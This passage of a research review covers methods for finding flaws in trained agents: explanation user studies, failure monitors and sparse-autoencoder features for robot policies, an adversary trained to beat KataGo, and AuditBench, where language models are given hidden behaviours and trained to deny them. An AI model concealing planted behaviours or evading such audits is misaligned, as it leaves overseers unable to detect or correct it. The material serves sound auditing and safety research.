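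The explanations were counterfactual images of the game screen. One network compresses the frame into 16 numbers, and training penalises it if another network can work out the agent's action from them. A generator learns to rebuild the frame from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities. To make a counterfactual, the method finds the smallest change to the agent's internal activity that makes another action likely, then has the generator rebuild the frame with the new probabilities.

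Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which agent had a malfunction and which of four objects it could not see. They then studied 20 screenshots with explanations and answered again. Half of the participants saw the generated images as explanations. The other half saw the most similar real frame, out of 25 million, in which the agent had acted differently.

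After seeing the generated images, 27 of 30 people (90%) picked the flawed agent, up from 17 (57%). Nobody in this group had identified the hidden object from the videos, but 60% did after seeing the images. In the group shown real frames, the number who picked correctly fell from 19 of 30 (63%) to 14 (47%), a drop that could be due to chance. The result is stronger than that of Greydanus and colleagues' similar test because both groups got a second look at the agents and only the group shown generated images improved.

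The explanations helped people find the flaw even though most of them were wrong. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) fed images made by Olson and colleagues' method back to the same two agents, which chose the intended new action only 18% and 17% of the time. Huber and colleagues suggest that the images still helped because the method does not change whatever the agent ignores. The ship never moved in the flawed agent's counterfactuals, and people noticed. This clue is available when a policy ignores an object completely, but it would be much less useful for a policy that detects the ship and misjudges its distance from a bullet.

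### Why judging a single policy is harder

Olson and colleagues told participants that one agent was faulty, showed them an agent without the fault for comparison, and gave them a list of four objects that included the right answer. An auditor who receives a single policy has none of these aids and must also consider that the policy may have no flaw.

A simple model can estimate how much the second agent helps. Suppose an explanation gives people a noisy impression of how suspicious a policy is, and these impressions follow bell curves of the same width, with a higher average for flawed policies. If people shown one policy of each kind pick the flawed one 90% of the time, the averages must be about 1.8 standard deviations apart. If people instead see one policy at a time and call it flawed when their impression is above the midpoint between the averages, they will catch 82% of flawed policies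 and wrongly flag 18% of sound ones.

If 5 policies in 100 are flawed, such an auditor will catch about 4 of them and raise about 17 false alarms. About four out of five reports will therefore be wrong, even though the explanation was 90% accurate in the two-agent test. Real auditors would probably do worse, because they would have to work out for themselves how suspicious a sound policy normally looks.

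Developers usually have an earlier version of a policy to compare with the current one. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) examines whether people can tell if their feedback has improved an agent. People tend to assume that it has, but they judged more accurately when they saw side-by-side demonstrations chosen to highlight differences between the old and new behaviour. Such demonstrations could help an auditor notice a flaw that an update introduced, but they won't reveal one that both versions share.

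### Understanding a strategy and diagnosing a crash

Results are weaker when people have to describe what a policy is doing. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, recruited 133 people to study three Pac-Man agents trained on different rewards. Participants watched short clips, with or without saliency maps, and picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's decisions.

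The choice of clips mattered more than the saliency maps. Participants who saw randomly chosen moments of play scored 1.5 on average, while those who saw moments at which the agent rated its best action far above its second best scored 2.5. Adding saliency maps lowered the average to 0.73 for the random clips and left it almost unchanged, at 2.55, for the others. Participants mentioned the maps in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was better when its attention was spread widely, but the attention was spread widely because the agent had not learned what was important.

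Like VIPER's weighting of states, this way of choosing clips relies on the agent's own estimates, so it may leave out dangers the agent has not learned to recognise.

In a 2023 study, Huber and colleagues showed people counterfactual images of Pac-Man agents. These people scored an average of 1.65 out of 3 at identifying what drove the three agents, compared with 1.18 for people who saw images made by Olson and colleagues' method and 0.8 for people given no explanation. Huber and colleagues report their result as 50% of the maximum, although 1.65 out of 3 is 55%, and contrast it with 37% in the saliency study. The two studies used different agents and scoring rules, so the comparison is only rough. Huber and colleagues also excluded 7 of the 30 people who saw the new images, some possibly for not looking at them, but nobody from the group without explanations. This may have made their method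 look more effective than it was.

Despite the better understanding, neither kind of counterfactual made a significant difference to how well participants chose which of two agents would survive longer or score more points. One reason may be that participants also needed to know which strategies work in Pac-Man, beyond knowing an agent's strategy.

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) tested whether explanations help people diagnose failures. Its method takes a car crash in a driving simulator and searches for a small change to the preceding actions that would have avoided it. Sixty people studied ten explained crashes and then diagnosed nine new ones without help. Half of them saw the full explanations during the study phase, while the rest saw only which action to change, not what to do instead.

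The two groups identified the responsible action in 42.59% and 42.22% of cases, and found a correction in 17.03% and 18.5%. Yet people who had seen the full explanations reported significantly more confidence in their understanding. No group went without explanations, so the study can't show whether either kind helped. Participants also diagnosed single crashes that they knew had happened. Someone could correctly say that the car should have braked two steps earlier without learning whether the policy had a general flaw.

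### Debugging as a test of explanations

Several recent projects let people ask about a policy's behaviour instead of giving them a fixed set of explanations. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a tool that searches recordings of an agent's behaviour. For example, a user can ask for clips in which a car starts in the top lane behind another vehicle and ends in the bottom lane. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a user study found such queries made people better at identifying faulty behaviour.

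The tool's main weakness in finding unknown flaws is that users can search only for conditions an expert has defined in advance. If nobody has defined a condition for wet roads, a user can't search for it. The designers first let people ask questions in their own words, but many were too vague to search for, such as "The Frog can jump longer", so they replaced free text with menus. The tool also searches only recorded behaviour, so it can't find a flaw that hasn't yet appeared there.

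Rachum and colleagues propose comparing explanation methods by how well they help an agent repair a policy. A coding agent built on a language model would receive a deliberately broken policy and one explanation method, which it could use repeatedly as it formed and tested hypotheses. The score would be the repaired policy's performance. The same agent would also attempt the repair without an explanation method, to show how much the method helped. They have published the design but no results.

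The proposed faults resemble mistakes that developers make. One policy controls cooling in a data centre using a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. Another collects treasure on a 6 × 6 grid after training with a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. A treasure worth 10 that takes four moves to reach then has a discounted value of 10 × 0.3³ = 0.27 rather than 9.7, so the policy chooses a treasure worth 1 on the next square over it.

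This would be a fairer test of practical value than asking people whether they feel they understand a policy. However, it would measure repair rather than discovery. The coding agent would start with the information that something was broken, and it might restore performance by retraining the policy without ever identifying the fault. Each trial would also begin with a broken policy, so a method that flagged every policy as suspect would not be penalized for false alarms.

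## What internal features reveal about failures of large robot policies

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs the movements of an arm. Developers usually start from a model that already relates pictures to text, then train it on robot demonstrations. OpenVLA and π0.5 are both of this kind, but they produce movements differently. OpenVLA outputs each movement as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values, much as a language model outputs words. In π0.5, a separate network called the action expert takes the activations of the picture-and-text model as input and produces a short sequence of continuous movements.

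Monitors that read a robot policy's internal activations can often tell failing episodes from successful ones in simulation. They are much worse at identifying what went wrong, and researchers have hardly tested whether auditors could use internal features to find flaws that nobody suspected. Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

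### An alarm without an explanation

*SAFE* (2025) describes an early failure detector for large robot policies. A small network reads the policy's last layer and outputs a failure score at every step. It learns from recorded episodes of several tasks, labelled only as successes or failures. Averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator, the detector's two versions had AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82 on tasks seen in training, and 0.77 and 0.78 on unseen tasks. The best alternative scored 0.74 on the unseen tasks.

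To set the alarm threshold, the researchers recorded how the score changed during successful episodes and used this to set an upper limit that varies over time. If they choose a false alarm rate of 10%, a new successful episode should have at least a 90% chance of staying below the limit from start to finish. This guarantee assumes that new episodes resemble the ones used to set the limit, which may not hold for an unfamiliar task.

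The detector adds less than a millisecond to each decision, but a rising score indicates only that the episode is probably failing.

### Fitting a sparse autoencoder to a robot policy

Ahmed and colleagues tried to get the alarm and the explanation from the same features. Their system, MIND, fits a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds each activation x as x̂ = b + Σ αᵢuᵢ, where αᵢ is the strength of feature i, uᵢ is its direction and b is a fixed offset. In symbols, the training objective is

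‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ.

The penalty, λ Σ αᵢ, slightly distorts the strengths. Suppose λ = 0.1, the activation is (1.2, 1.6), the offset is zero and one feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A strength of 2 rebuilds the activation exactly and has a loss of 0.2. A strength of 1.95 is slightly inaccurate but has a lower loss, 0.0025 + 0.195 = 0.1975. Several other studies avoid the penalty by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, often 64, and setting the rest to zero.

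For OpenVLA, MIND uses activations from one layer, each made up of 4,096 numbers. It learns 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active at a time. It encodes each token separately, whether the token represents an image patch, a word of the instruction or part of the robot's next movement.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested their autoencoders by replacing a policy's activations with the reconstructions while the robot worked. π0.5 still succeeded at least 95% of the time at every layer tested. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68% to 35% at the last layer and to 0% at a middle layer, even though the reconstruction there accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the activations. A tiny error can change which of 256 possible action values OpenVLA picks, and such errors build up, typically until the arm stalls.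 The features of an accurate autoencoder can therefore leave out something the policy needs.

Jin and colleagues also proposed a way to choose which features to study. They found the turning points in the gripper's path, grouped similar ones into events such as a grasp, and ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at those events. Suppressing single high-ranked features measurably lowered OpenVLA's success rate. In π0.5, the vision-language model barely reacted to single-feature edits. The action expert failed when they edited features chosen by almost any activity-based ranking, so its failures reveal little about any one feature. The method also misses events that don't change the gripper's path, such as an object slipping from its grasp.

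### Testing whether a feature deserves its name

A person who looks at a feature's strongest examples can easily see a pattern that does not hold elsewhere. Ahmed and colleagues guarded against this by fixing a list of concepts before they examined any activations. Some concepts describe the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe a decision, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator labels each frame with the concepts that apply to it.

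A feature is named after a concept if the concept is true in at least 90% of the cases in which the feature is active (precision), the feature is active in at least 5% of the cases in which the concept is true (recall), and the feature has been active at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the one with the highest recall is used. Suppose a feature is active in 100 frames, the bowl is grasped in 95 of them, and the recordings contain 1,000 frames with a grasped bowl. The precision is 0.95 and the recall is 0.095, so the feature is named "bowl grasped" even though it misses 905 of the 1,000 frames. When the feature is active, the bowl is probably in the gripper, but its inactivity alone is little evidence that the gripper is empty.

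The researchers then applied the same thresholds to new episodes. For OpenVLA, they chose names using nine tasks and 12 starting arrangements of the objects, then tested them on eight other arrangements and a tenth task. Names for both states and decisions passed. No names passed for the model's individual neurons, random directions or an autoencoder fitted to an untrained copy of OpenVLA. The comparison with the untrained copy matters because the usual quality scores often don't distinguish trained models from untrained ones, as Heap and colleagues found for language models.

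The fixed list makes the names more trustworthy but limits what they can reveal. If a robot relied on a white background, no feature could be named for it unless someone had thought to put "white background" on the list. Adebayo and colleagues found the same problem with concept activation.

### Forcing a feature on

Ahmed and colleagues next tested whether the named features drive the policy's actions. They held one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength while the simulated robot ran. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of the 14 movement concepts tested. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, and where they measured distance, the arm was 5 to 22 centimetres from its normal path after 20 steps. Forcing other features or random directions to comparable levels raised the share by no more than 8 percentage points.

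In π0.5, a feature named +x was reliably active when the arm moved in the +x direction, but forcing it on made the arm move the other way. The share of steps towards +x fell from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% when random features were forced on. The researchers argue that the name is still right, because probes trained on labels for the same decision also point the wrong way. They attribute the reversal to how π0.5 represents decisions. But although the name passed a strict test on new episodes, an auditor who used it to predict the effect of forcing the feature on would get the direction wrong, so it is not a faithful explanation in the usual sense.

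### From features to an alarm

For each named feature, MIND's alarm tracks whether the feature is active now, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has recently switched on or off. In the basic version, the failure score is a weighted sum of these numbers, s = w₀ + Σ wⱼzⱼ. It therefore splits exactly into contributions:

s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ),

where z̄ⱼ is the average value in successful episodes and s̄ is the corresponding score. Suppose "bowl grasped" is normally active in half of recent frames, has a weight of −4 and has not been active at all. It adds 2 to the score. If "gripper closing next" is normally active in 10% of recent frames, has a weight of 3 and is now at 40%, it adds 0.9. The missing grasp is then responsible for about 69% of the increase.

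Ahmed and colleagues compared this alarm with one that reads all the activity in the same layers, without names. The AUROCs were as follows, with 95% intervals for the physical robot:

| Policy and tasks | Named features | All activity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three simulated task sets | 1.00, 0.89, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.91, 0.92 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| π0.5, physical robot, pot and lid | 0.70 (0.44–0.95) | 0.74 (0.45–0.93) |
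| π0.5, physical robot, stacking cups | 0.60 (0.33–0.86) | 0.61 (0.32–0.85) |

In simulation, naming the features reduced detection performance little or not at all. On π0.5, the named features did slightly better on other measures, catching 99% of failures instead of 95% and raising the alarm a median of 10 steps after the failure began instead of 25. The false alarm rate fell from 6% to 3%, but that is a difference of only about two of the 88 successful test episodes. The π0.5 score of 0.991 came from a tree-based monitor, not the weighted sum, so the exact split into contributions does not apply to it.

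On the physical robot, every interval in the table includes 0.5, so neither monitor was clearly better than guessing. Ahmed and colleagues tried a few other combinations of the named features, and the best reached 0.84 and 0.70. The first of these caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm in eight successes. But picking the best of several monitors tends to overstate how well it would do on new attempts.

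The small number of attempts, 19 and 22, was probably not the main problem, because the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00 when the researchers cut the simulated OpenVLA data to the same size. They blame the operator's quick reactions, which left only 9–14% of the frames in a failed robot attempt after the failure began, compared with about 65% in the OpenVLA simulations. That explanation is plausible, but it also means the best simulated results come from robots that were allowed to keep failing for a long time, which a real operator would prevent.

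The alarm also has to learn from recorded failures. In the cup task, it caught all six failures at the second cup but missed all four at the first, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the alarm had learned to recognise. A flaw that has not yet caused a failure would be even harder to detect.

### Naming the wrong failure

When the alarm sounds, a language model turns the feature record into a short diagnosis, which is more useful to an engineer than a failure score alone. In one OpenVLA episode, the largest contributions came from the unusual inactivity of features that are normally always active (32%) and from the decision to close the gripper (30%), while no feature for a grasped bowl became active. The diagnosis was that the policy had repeatedly decided to close the gripper without achieving a lasting grasp.

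The diagnoses were usually wrong about the type of failure. They matched the simulator's category in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. A simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right, so the language model did not improve accuracy. On π0.5 in simulation, the diagnosis was right for 33% of detected failures and the rule for 36%. On the physical robot, the diagnosis was right in 3 of the 8 pot-and-lid failures that the researchers could score.

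Between 85% and 89% of the language model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and moving in the OpenVLA episodes matched the record. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the listed concepts do not cover the phases that distinguish one failure from another. On the physical robot, features for holding the lid also became active briefly in attempts where the robot never grasped it. The diagnosis was then that the robot had failed to place the lid, when it had failed to pick it up.

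Even a correct failure category would not identify the underlying flaw. A failure labeled "the lid was never grasped" could result from poor depth perception, reliance on where the lid usually sits, or bad luck.

### Whether the warning comes in time

An alarm is of limited use if the robot can no longer recover when it sounds. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, therefore measured warnings against the point of no return, after which the policy almost never succeeds. They ran OpenVLA on ten long LIBERO tasks, 50 times each, and estimated the point of no return for failed episodes in the test set as follows:

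1. Choose a moment in the failed episode and restore the simulator to its exact state.
2. Run the policy from there four times, with some randomness in its actions.
3. Record the share of these runs that succeed.
4. Repeat at other moments, and find the earliest one after which the share never exceeds 10%.

With four runs, a success rate of 10% or less means that all four failed. This measure is coarse, because a robot that still had a 25% chance of success would fail all four runs 32% of the time. Runs that start late can also fail because time runs out, so the researchers left the latest points of no return out of their main comparison.

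Before the point of no return, a predictor based on sparse autoencoder features had an AUROC of 0.71, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.79. Raw activations scored 0.65, and the intervals overlap. The choice of alarm threshold involved a steep trade-off:

| Alarm threshold | Successes with a false alarm | Failures with a warning in time | Median warning before the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
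| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

About half the episodes in this experiment failed. If a policy failed only 5% of the time and the warning and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 100 episodes at the strictest threshold would produce fewer than two useful warnings and about 13 false alarms.

Even the AUROC of 0.71 may depend heavily on detecting which tasks are hard, rather than which attempts will fail. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts at putting a book in a caddy but only 12% of attempts at putting two moka pots on a stove. A predictor that scored each episode only by its task's failure rate would have an AUROC of about 0.70 over all 500 episodes, though the comparison is rough because the 0.71 comes from a smaller selection of episodes. The physical-robot test in *SAFE* avoided the problem of differing failure rates by collecting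 30 successes and 30 failures for each of its 13 tasks.

The features also come from the first layer of OpenVLA, averaged over the image. The model has done little processing by then, so a detector that used the camera image directly might do just as well. In that case the method would be just as useful as an alarm, but its success would be weak evidence that the policy itself represents its coming failure.

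Rogers and colleagues then looked for individual features that accompany failure. For each feature, they counted the successes among the 30 episodes in which it was most active. For four features, 29 of the 30 episodes had failed. For three of these, however, all 30 episodes came from the task with the two moka pots. About 26 of 30 randomly chosen episodes of that task would fail anyway. The fourth, feature 480, is more interesting because its failures came from four tasks. In the moka-pot task, it became active when the robot touched a pot but did not move it to the stove.

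To describe features automatically, Rogers and colleagues showed a vision-language model clips in which a feature's activity rose. They tested each description by having a second model use it to predict the feature's activity in new clips. The average AUROC was 0.76, against 0.58 for descriptions taken from other features. Quality varied a lot, and one description did worse than guessing. They treat individual descriptions as hypotheses and the features as markers of failure, not causes.

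This is closer to discovering flaws than an alarm is, because it finds a pattern across episodes that no one specified in advance. But OpenVLA fails at the moka-pot task 88% of the time, so anyone who watched a few recordings would probably notice that it gets stuck at the pot. A more informative test would be whether the method can find a pattern that occurs in one episode in 500.

### General skills or memorised episodes

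Features are most useful to an auditor if they mean the same thing in new situations. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found that most do not. They judged 95 of 120 randomly chosen features interpretable, but many of these each corresponded to a single recorded scene. Their classifier labelled 97% of features as memorised in π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO, 89% in a version trained on the larger and more varied DROID dataset, and more than 99% in OpenVLA.

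The classifier learned from 30 features that the researchers had labelled by hand, half of them general and half memorised. For LIBERO, it calculates the probability that a feature is general as

σ(−4.20 + 1.89n + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r),

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Here n is the average number of times the feature switches on in the episodes where it appears, c is the share of episodes in which it appears, a is its average peak strength, and r is the average share of an episode for which it stays on.

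This formula favours features that switch on repeatedly. A feature that comes on once in every episode, stays on for a tenth of it and has a peak strength of 1 gets a 0.49 probability of being general. If it came on twice in each episode, the probability would be 0.87. A feature for finishing the task is therefore at a disadvantage, because a robot finishes only once. Swann and colleagues found a feature of this kind that was active in more than 99% of episodes, yet its probability was only 0.58. They acknowledge that some features that look general do not fit their categories. They also left ambiguous cases out of the labelled examples, so the classifier's near-perfect accuracy on those examples is weak evidence of its accuracy on the thousands of features it went on to classify. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four measures, adds three and also trains a classifier on hand-checked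 features.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the high share of memorised features to Swann and colleagues' method. They say Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens of a frame before fitting the autoencoder, which mixes the scene with the upcoming movement. They also object that a person named the features and never tested the names on other episodes. When Ahmed and colleagues encoded each token separately and tested the names, they found many features that kept their meaning.

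The two results are closer than this argument suggests. On OpenVLA, at most 59 of MIND's 16,384 features (less than 0.4%) kept their names with new starting arrangements, and Swann and colleagues classified about 0.45% of OpenVLA's features as general. The counts measure different things, since a feature without a name in MIND may have a general meaning that was not on the list. But neither study shows that general features make up a large share of OpenVLA's features. Ahmed and colleagues do show that a small number of well-tested features can be enough for an alarm.

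Swann and colleagues also forced on a feature that is normally active when the gripper is lined up above an object, and the robot hovered over the object without picking it up. Forcing on another feature, associated with carrying, made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. They tested each of these two features in three tasks. Many other features with a clear meaning had little or no predictable effect.

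The memorised features may be the more interesting ones for finding flaws, because a robot that replays one demonstration could fail when the scene changes. Swann and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a monitor that warns when a policy relies on memorised features. The monitor would have to distinguish harmful replay from ordinary use of a familiar routine, which could be hard if nearly all of a policy's features count as memorised.

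### Policies that barely use the instruction

One important flaw in these models is that they can ignore what they are told. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, measured this in simulation by changing or removing the instruction. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes. Removing the instruction had very different effects depending on the model and the type of task:

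| Policy and tasks | Success with the instruction | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, different objects | 100% | 96% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, different goals in one scene | 98% | 12% |
| π0.5, different objects | 91% | 32% |
| π0.5, different goals in one scene | 93% | 6% |
| SmolVLA, different objects | 89% | 0% |

OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements, hardly needs the instruction when the objects on the table make the task obvious, but it does need it when a scene allows several goals. Grant and colleagues' results from more than 420,000 episodes support the claim that most of the models give the instruction less weight than the picture when the picture already shows what to do. This is narrower than the claim in their earlier abstract, based on about 25,000 episodes and three models, that vision "completely dominates" language.

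Linear probes on the late layers could identify the type of instruction with more than 99% accuracy, so the models had taken in the instruction and the failure lay in how they used it. In four of five models, editing the activations at the positions the instruction normally occupies made the robot choose the right goal without any instruction, while random edits did not.

Grant and colleagues ran another experiment that is harder to interpret. They recorded π0.5's activity during one task and wrote it into the last two layers of the action expert during another. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the arm moved more like it had in the first task. When they used random activity of the same size instead, the result was at chance. In 50 trials on a physical arm, they moved the original object 10–15 centimetres before replaying the activity, and the arm went to the object's old position every time. They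 conclude that the policy stores movements as fixed positions in the workspace, which would explain why moving an object slightly can make such policies fail.

But the last two layers of a network that produces movements probably come close to specifying the movement. Replaying them could reproduce the old path even in a policy that had located the object correctly, and without the replay, Grant and colleagues' arm did go to the object's new position. Ahmed and colleagues similarly found that, at an earlier layer of their physical robot's action expert, 57–59% of the variation at the final processing step was a copy of the movement being produced. The replay experiment shows what the last two layers contain, but is weaker evidence about why the policy fails when left alone. The replay's effect was much smaller in some other models, at 52% for SmolVLA and 57% for GR00T N1.5.

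Thirty episodes with a negated instruction were enough to expose the original flaw in π0.5, without access to the model's internals, and tests with moved objects had already shown that these policies are fragile. Grant and colleagues also trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders, but removing a single feature had no effect in 28–92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried, depending on the model. They think the models spread each concept over several features. If so, an auditor who switches features off one at a time could wrongly conclude that a policy does not depend on a concept.

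## Whether looking inside finds more than testing behaviour

Grant and colleagues needed only 30 test episodes to show that π0.5 can ignore a negated instruction. Testing has also exposed serious flaws in other large policies. Two recent benchmarks compare testing with internal analysis on language models. In AuditBench, the most successful tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. In Pando, one kind of internal method gave a small but consistent advantage, while sparse autoencoders gave none.

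### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. The researchers estimate that with 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

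They trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo:

1. Start the adversary with random parameters and pair it with a frozen early version of KataGo.
2. When the adversary looks ahead, use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Train the adversary only on its own moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
4. When the adversary wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo or let KataGo search more.

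The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its parameters, which the researchers call grey-box access.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, by tricking it into ending the game too early. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, and 72% of 50 games against KataGo with 10 million steps. The second adversary loses to amateurs, but it lures KataGo into building a large group of stones that loops round and connects to itself, then surrounds and captures the group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

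The researchers did not know about this weakness until they trained the adversary. One of them, an expert player, then learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. This counts as fully discovering a flaw, because people could describe it and reproduce it.

The search took a lot of computation, the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor, or about 14% of what was used to train KataGo. It also needed a clear definition of failure, which in Go is a lost game. To find a hidden political bias this way, researchers would first have to decide how to score it.

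Robot tasks also have a clear definition of failure. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested robot policies on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks, and moving the camera was enough to make them fail. Such a test takes far fewer resources than training an adversary, but someone has to think of the changes to test.

### Tracing the Go flaw afterwards

A player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, which are called its liberties. In the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, argued that the network miscounts the liberties of looped groups. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Such a network could count liberties simply by adding each stone's liberties to the total from its neighbour and passing on the sum. This works for a group shaped like a chain or a tree, but not for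 a ring. If a ring has three liberties, the total is 3 after one trip round. Because the network keeps no record of where the count began, a second trip raises the total to 6, which makes the group look safer than it is.

Wu edited positions and found that KataGo's error disappeared when the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself, even if it still enclosed the same stones. Wu also estimated that large loops of the dangerous kind occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so self-play did little to train the network to use a better method. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

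Wang and colleagues looked for the flaw inside the network. They compared activations on pairs of nearly identical positions, only one of which contained a complete loop. Layer 26 has 256 channels, each a grid with one number per board point. Two or three of these channels differed strongly across the whole board, and the same ones stood out when they compared KataGo with a later version trained on looped positions. As a control, they edited a position whose loop was already broken, and these channels showed nothing unusual.

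This links the channels to the flaw, but the researchers warn that the channels may not be its root cause. Differences between the two versions of KataGo were already pronounced by about layer 21. More importantly for finding flaws, the researchers could construct the pairs only because they already knew that loops mattered. Haoxing Du, who studied the network of a different Go program, Leela Zero, said another group had looked into a related problem with liberty counting but did not get very far. Du thought a rough explanation of the attack was probably within reach.

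A full explanation might have helped with repairs, which have been difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them:

- KataGo's developers added looped positions to its training. The original adversary stopped winning, but a new one won 56% of games against a May 2024 version with 65,536 search steps per move.
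- The researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation spent on the defended program, won 81% of games when that program had 512 search steps.
- They replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly. It too lost to attacks on looped groups.

The last result is evidence against blaming convolution, although Wu had said that a transformer might or might not have the same problem. It is still plausible that self-play contains too few large loops, which was the other half of Wu's explanation. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolution with transformer layers in a network that lowered the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91% across 24 games from the original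 attack. However, the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested had also done well against old attacks.

One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries found a different flaw. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu reported a diagnosis that required only the network's outputs. The network's predictions for these positions stayed the same when the repetition rule changed, which suggests that it had not learned that the rule mattered there.

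Wu also pointed out that looped groups come in a huge number of varieties, and once an adversary has found one that wins, it has little pressure to find others. An explanation of how the network judges looped groups in general could cover all the varieties, but none of these studies produced one.

### Auditing 56 language models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools by giving each one to the same auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. For example, one copy subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

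The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours by training models on either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. A milder method used only examples of good concealment, while a stricter one also penalised confessions. With two ways to plant each behaviour and two ways to train concealment, this gave 56 models.

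The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 conditions it had one extra tool. It finished each investigation with up to ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. Each condition had 16 runs per model. These are some of the results:

| What the auditor had | Success rate |
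|---|---|
| Chat and batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of answers with fixed opening words | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the same three techniques, without batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

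All of these are black-box methods except steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations to push its answers a certain way. The three batch tools work because a model that hides a behaviour when answering as an assistant may still show it in other kinds of text. When the model that favours Anthropic researchers wrote the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one mildly concealed version and 14 of 16 on the other. It rarely did so through chat, and none of the white-box tools helped.

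Besides honesty steering, the white-box tools were a second kind of steering, sparse autoencoder features, activation oracles and the logit lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, and the logit lens converts activations from a middle layer directly into predicted words. On average, the effect of the five tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

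| Behaviour planted with | Concealment training | Change from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Milder | Roughly none |
| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

The gains and losses nearly cancel on average, but results differed between tools. Honesty steering lowered performance by 13 points, so the other four tools must have raised it by about 3 points on average. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering did best. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any of the four types of model.

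The comparison also favoured the batch tools. The auditor could write up to 25,000 tokens, but tool outputs did not count towards this limit, and one call to a batch tool could return 100 responses. The sparse autoencoder, activation oracle and logit lens tools analysed 50 fixed, generic prompts. If a behaviour appears only when the user works at Anthropic, activations from those prompts may contain no sign of it. AuditBench therefore shows which tools helped this auditor most, but not which would help most given equal resources.

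Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, and the auditor is told this in the instructions. There is therefore no false alarm rate to compare with the success rates, and the auditor is not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right.

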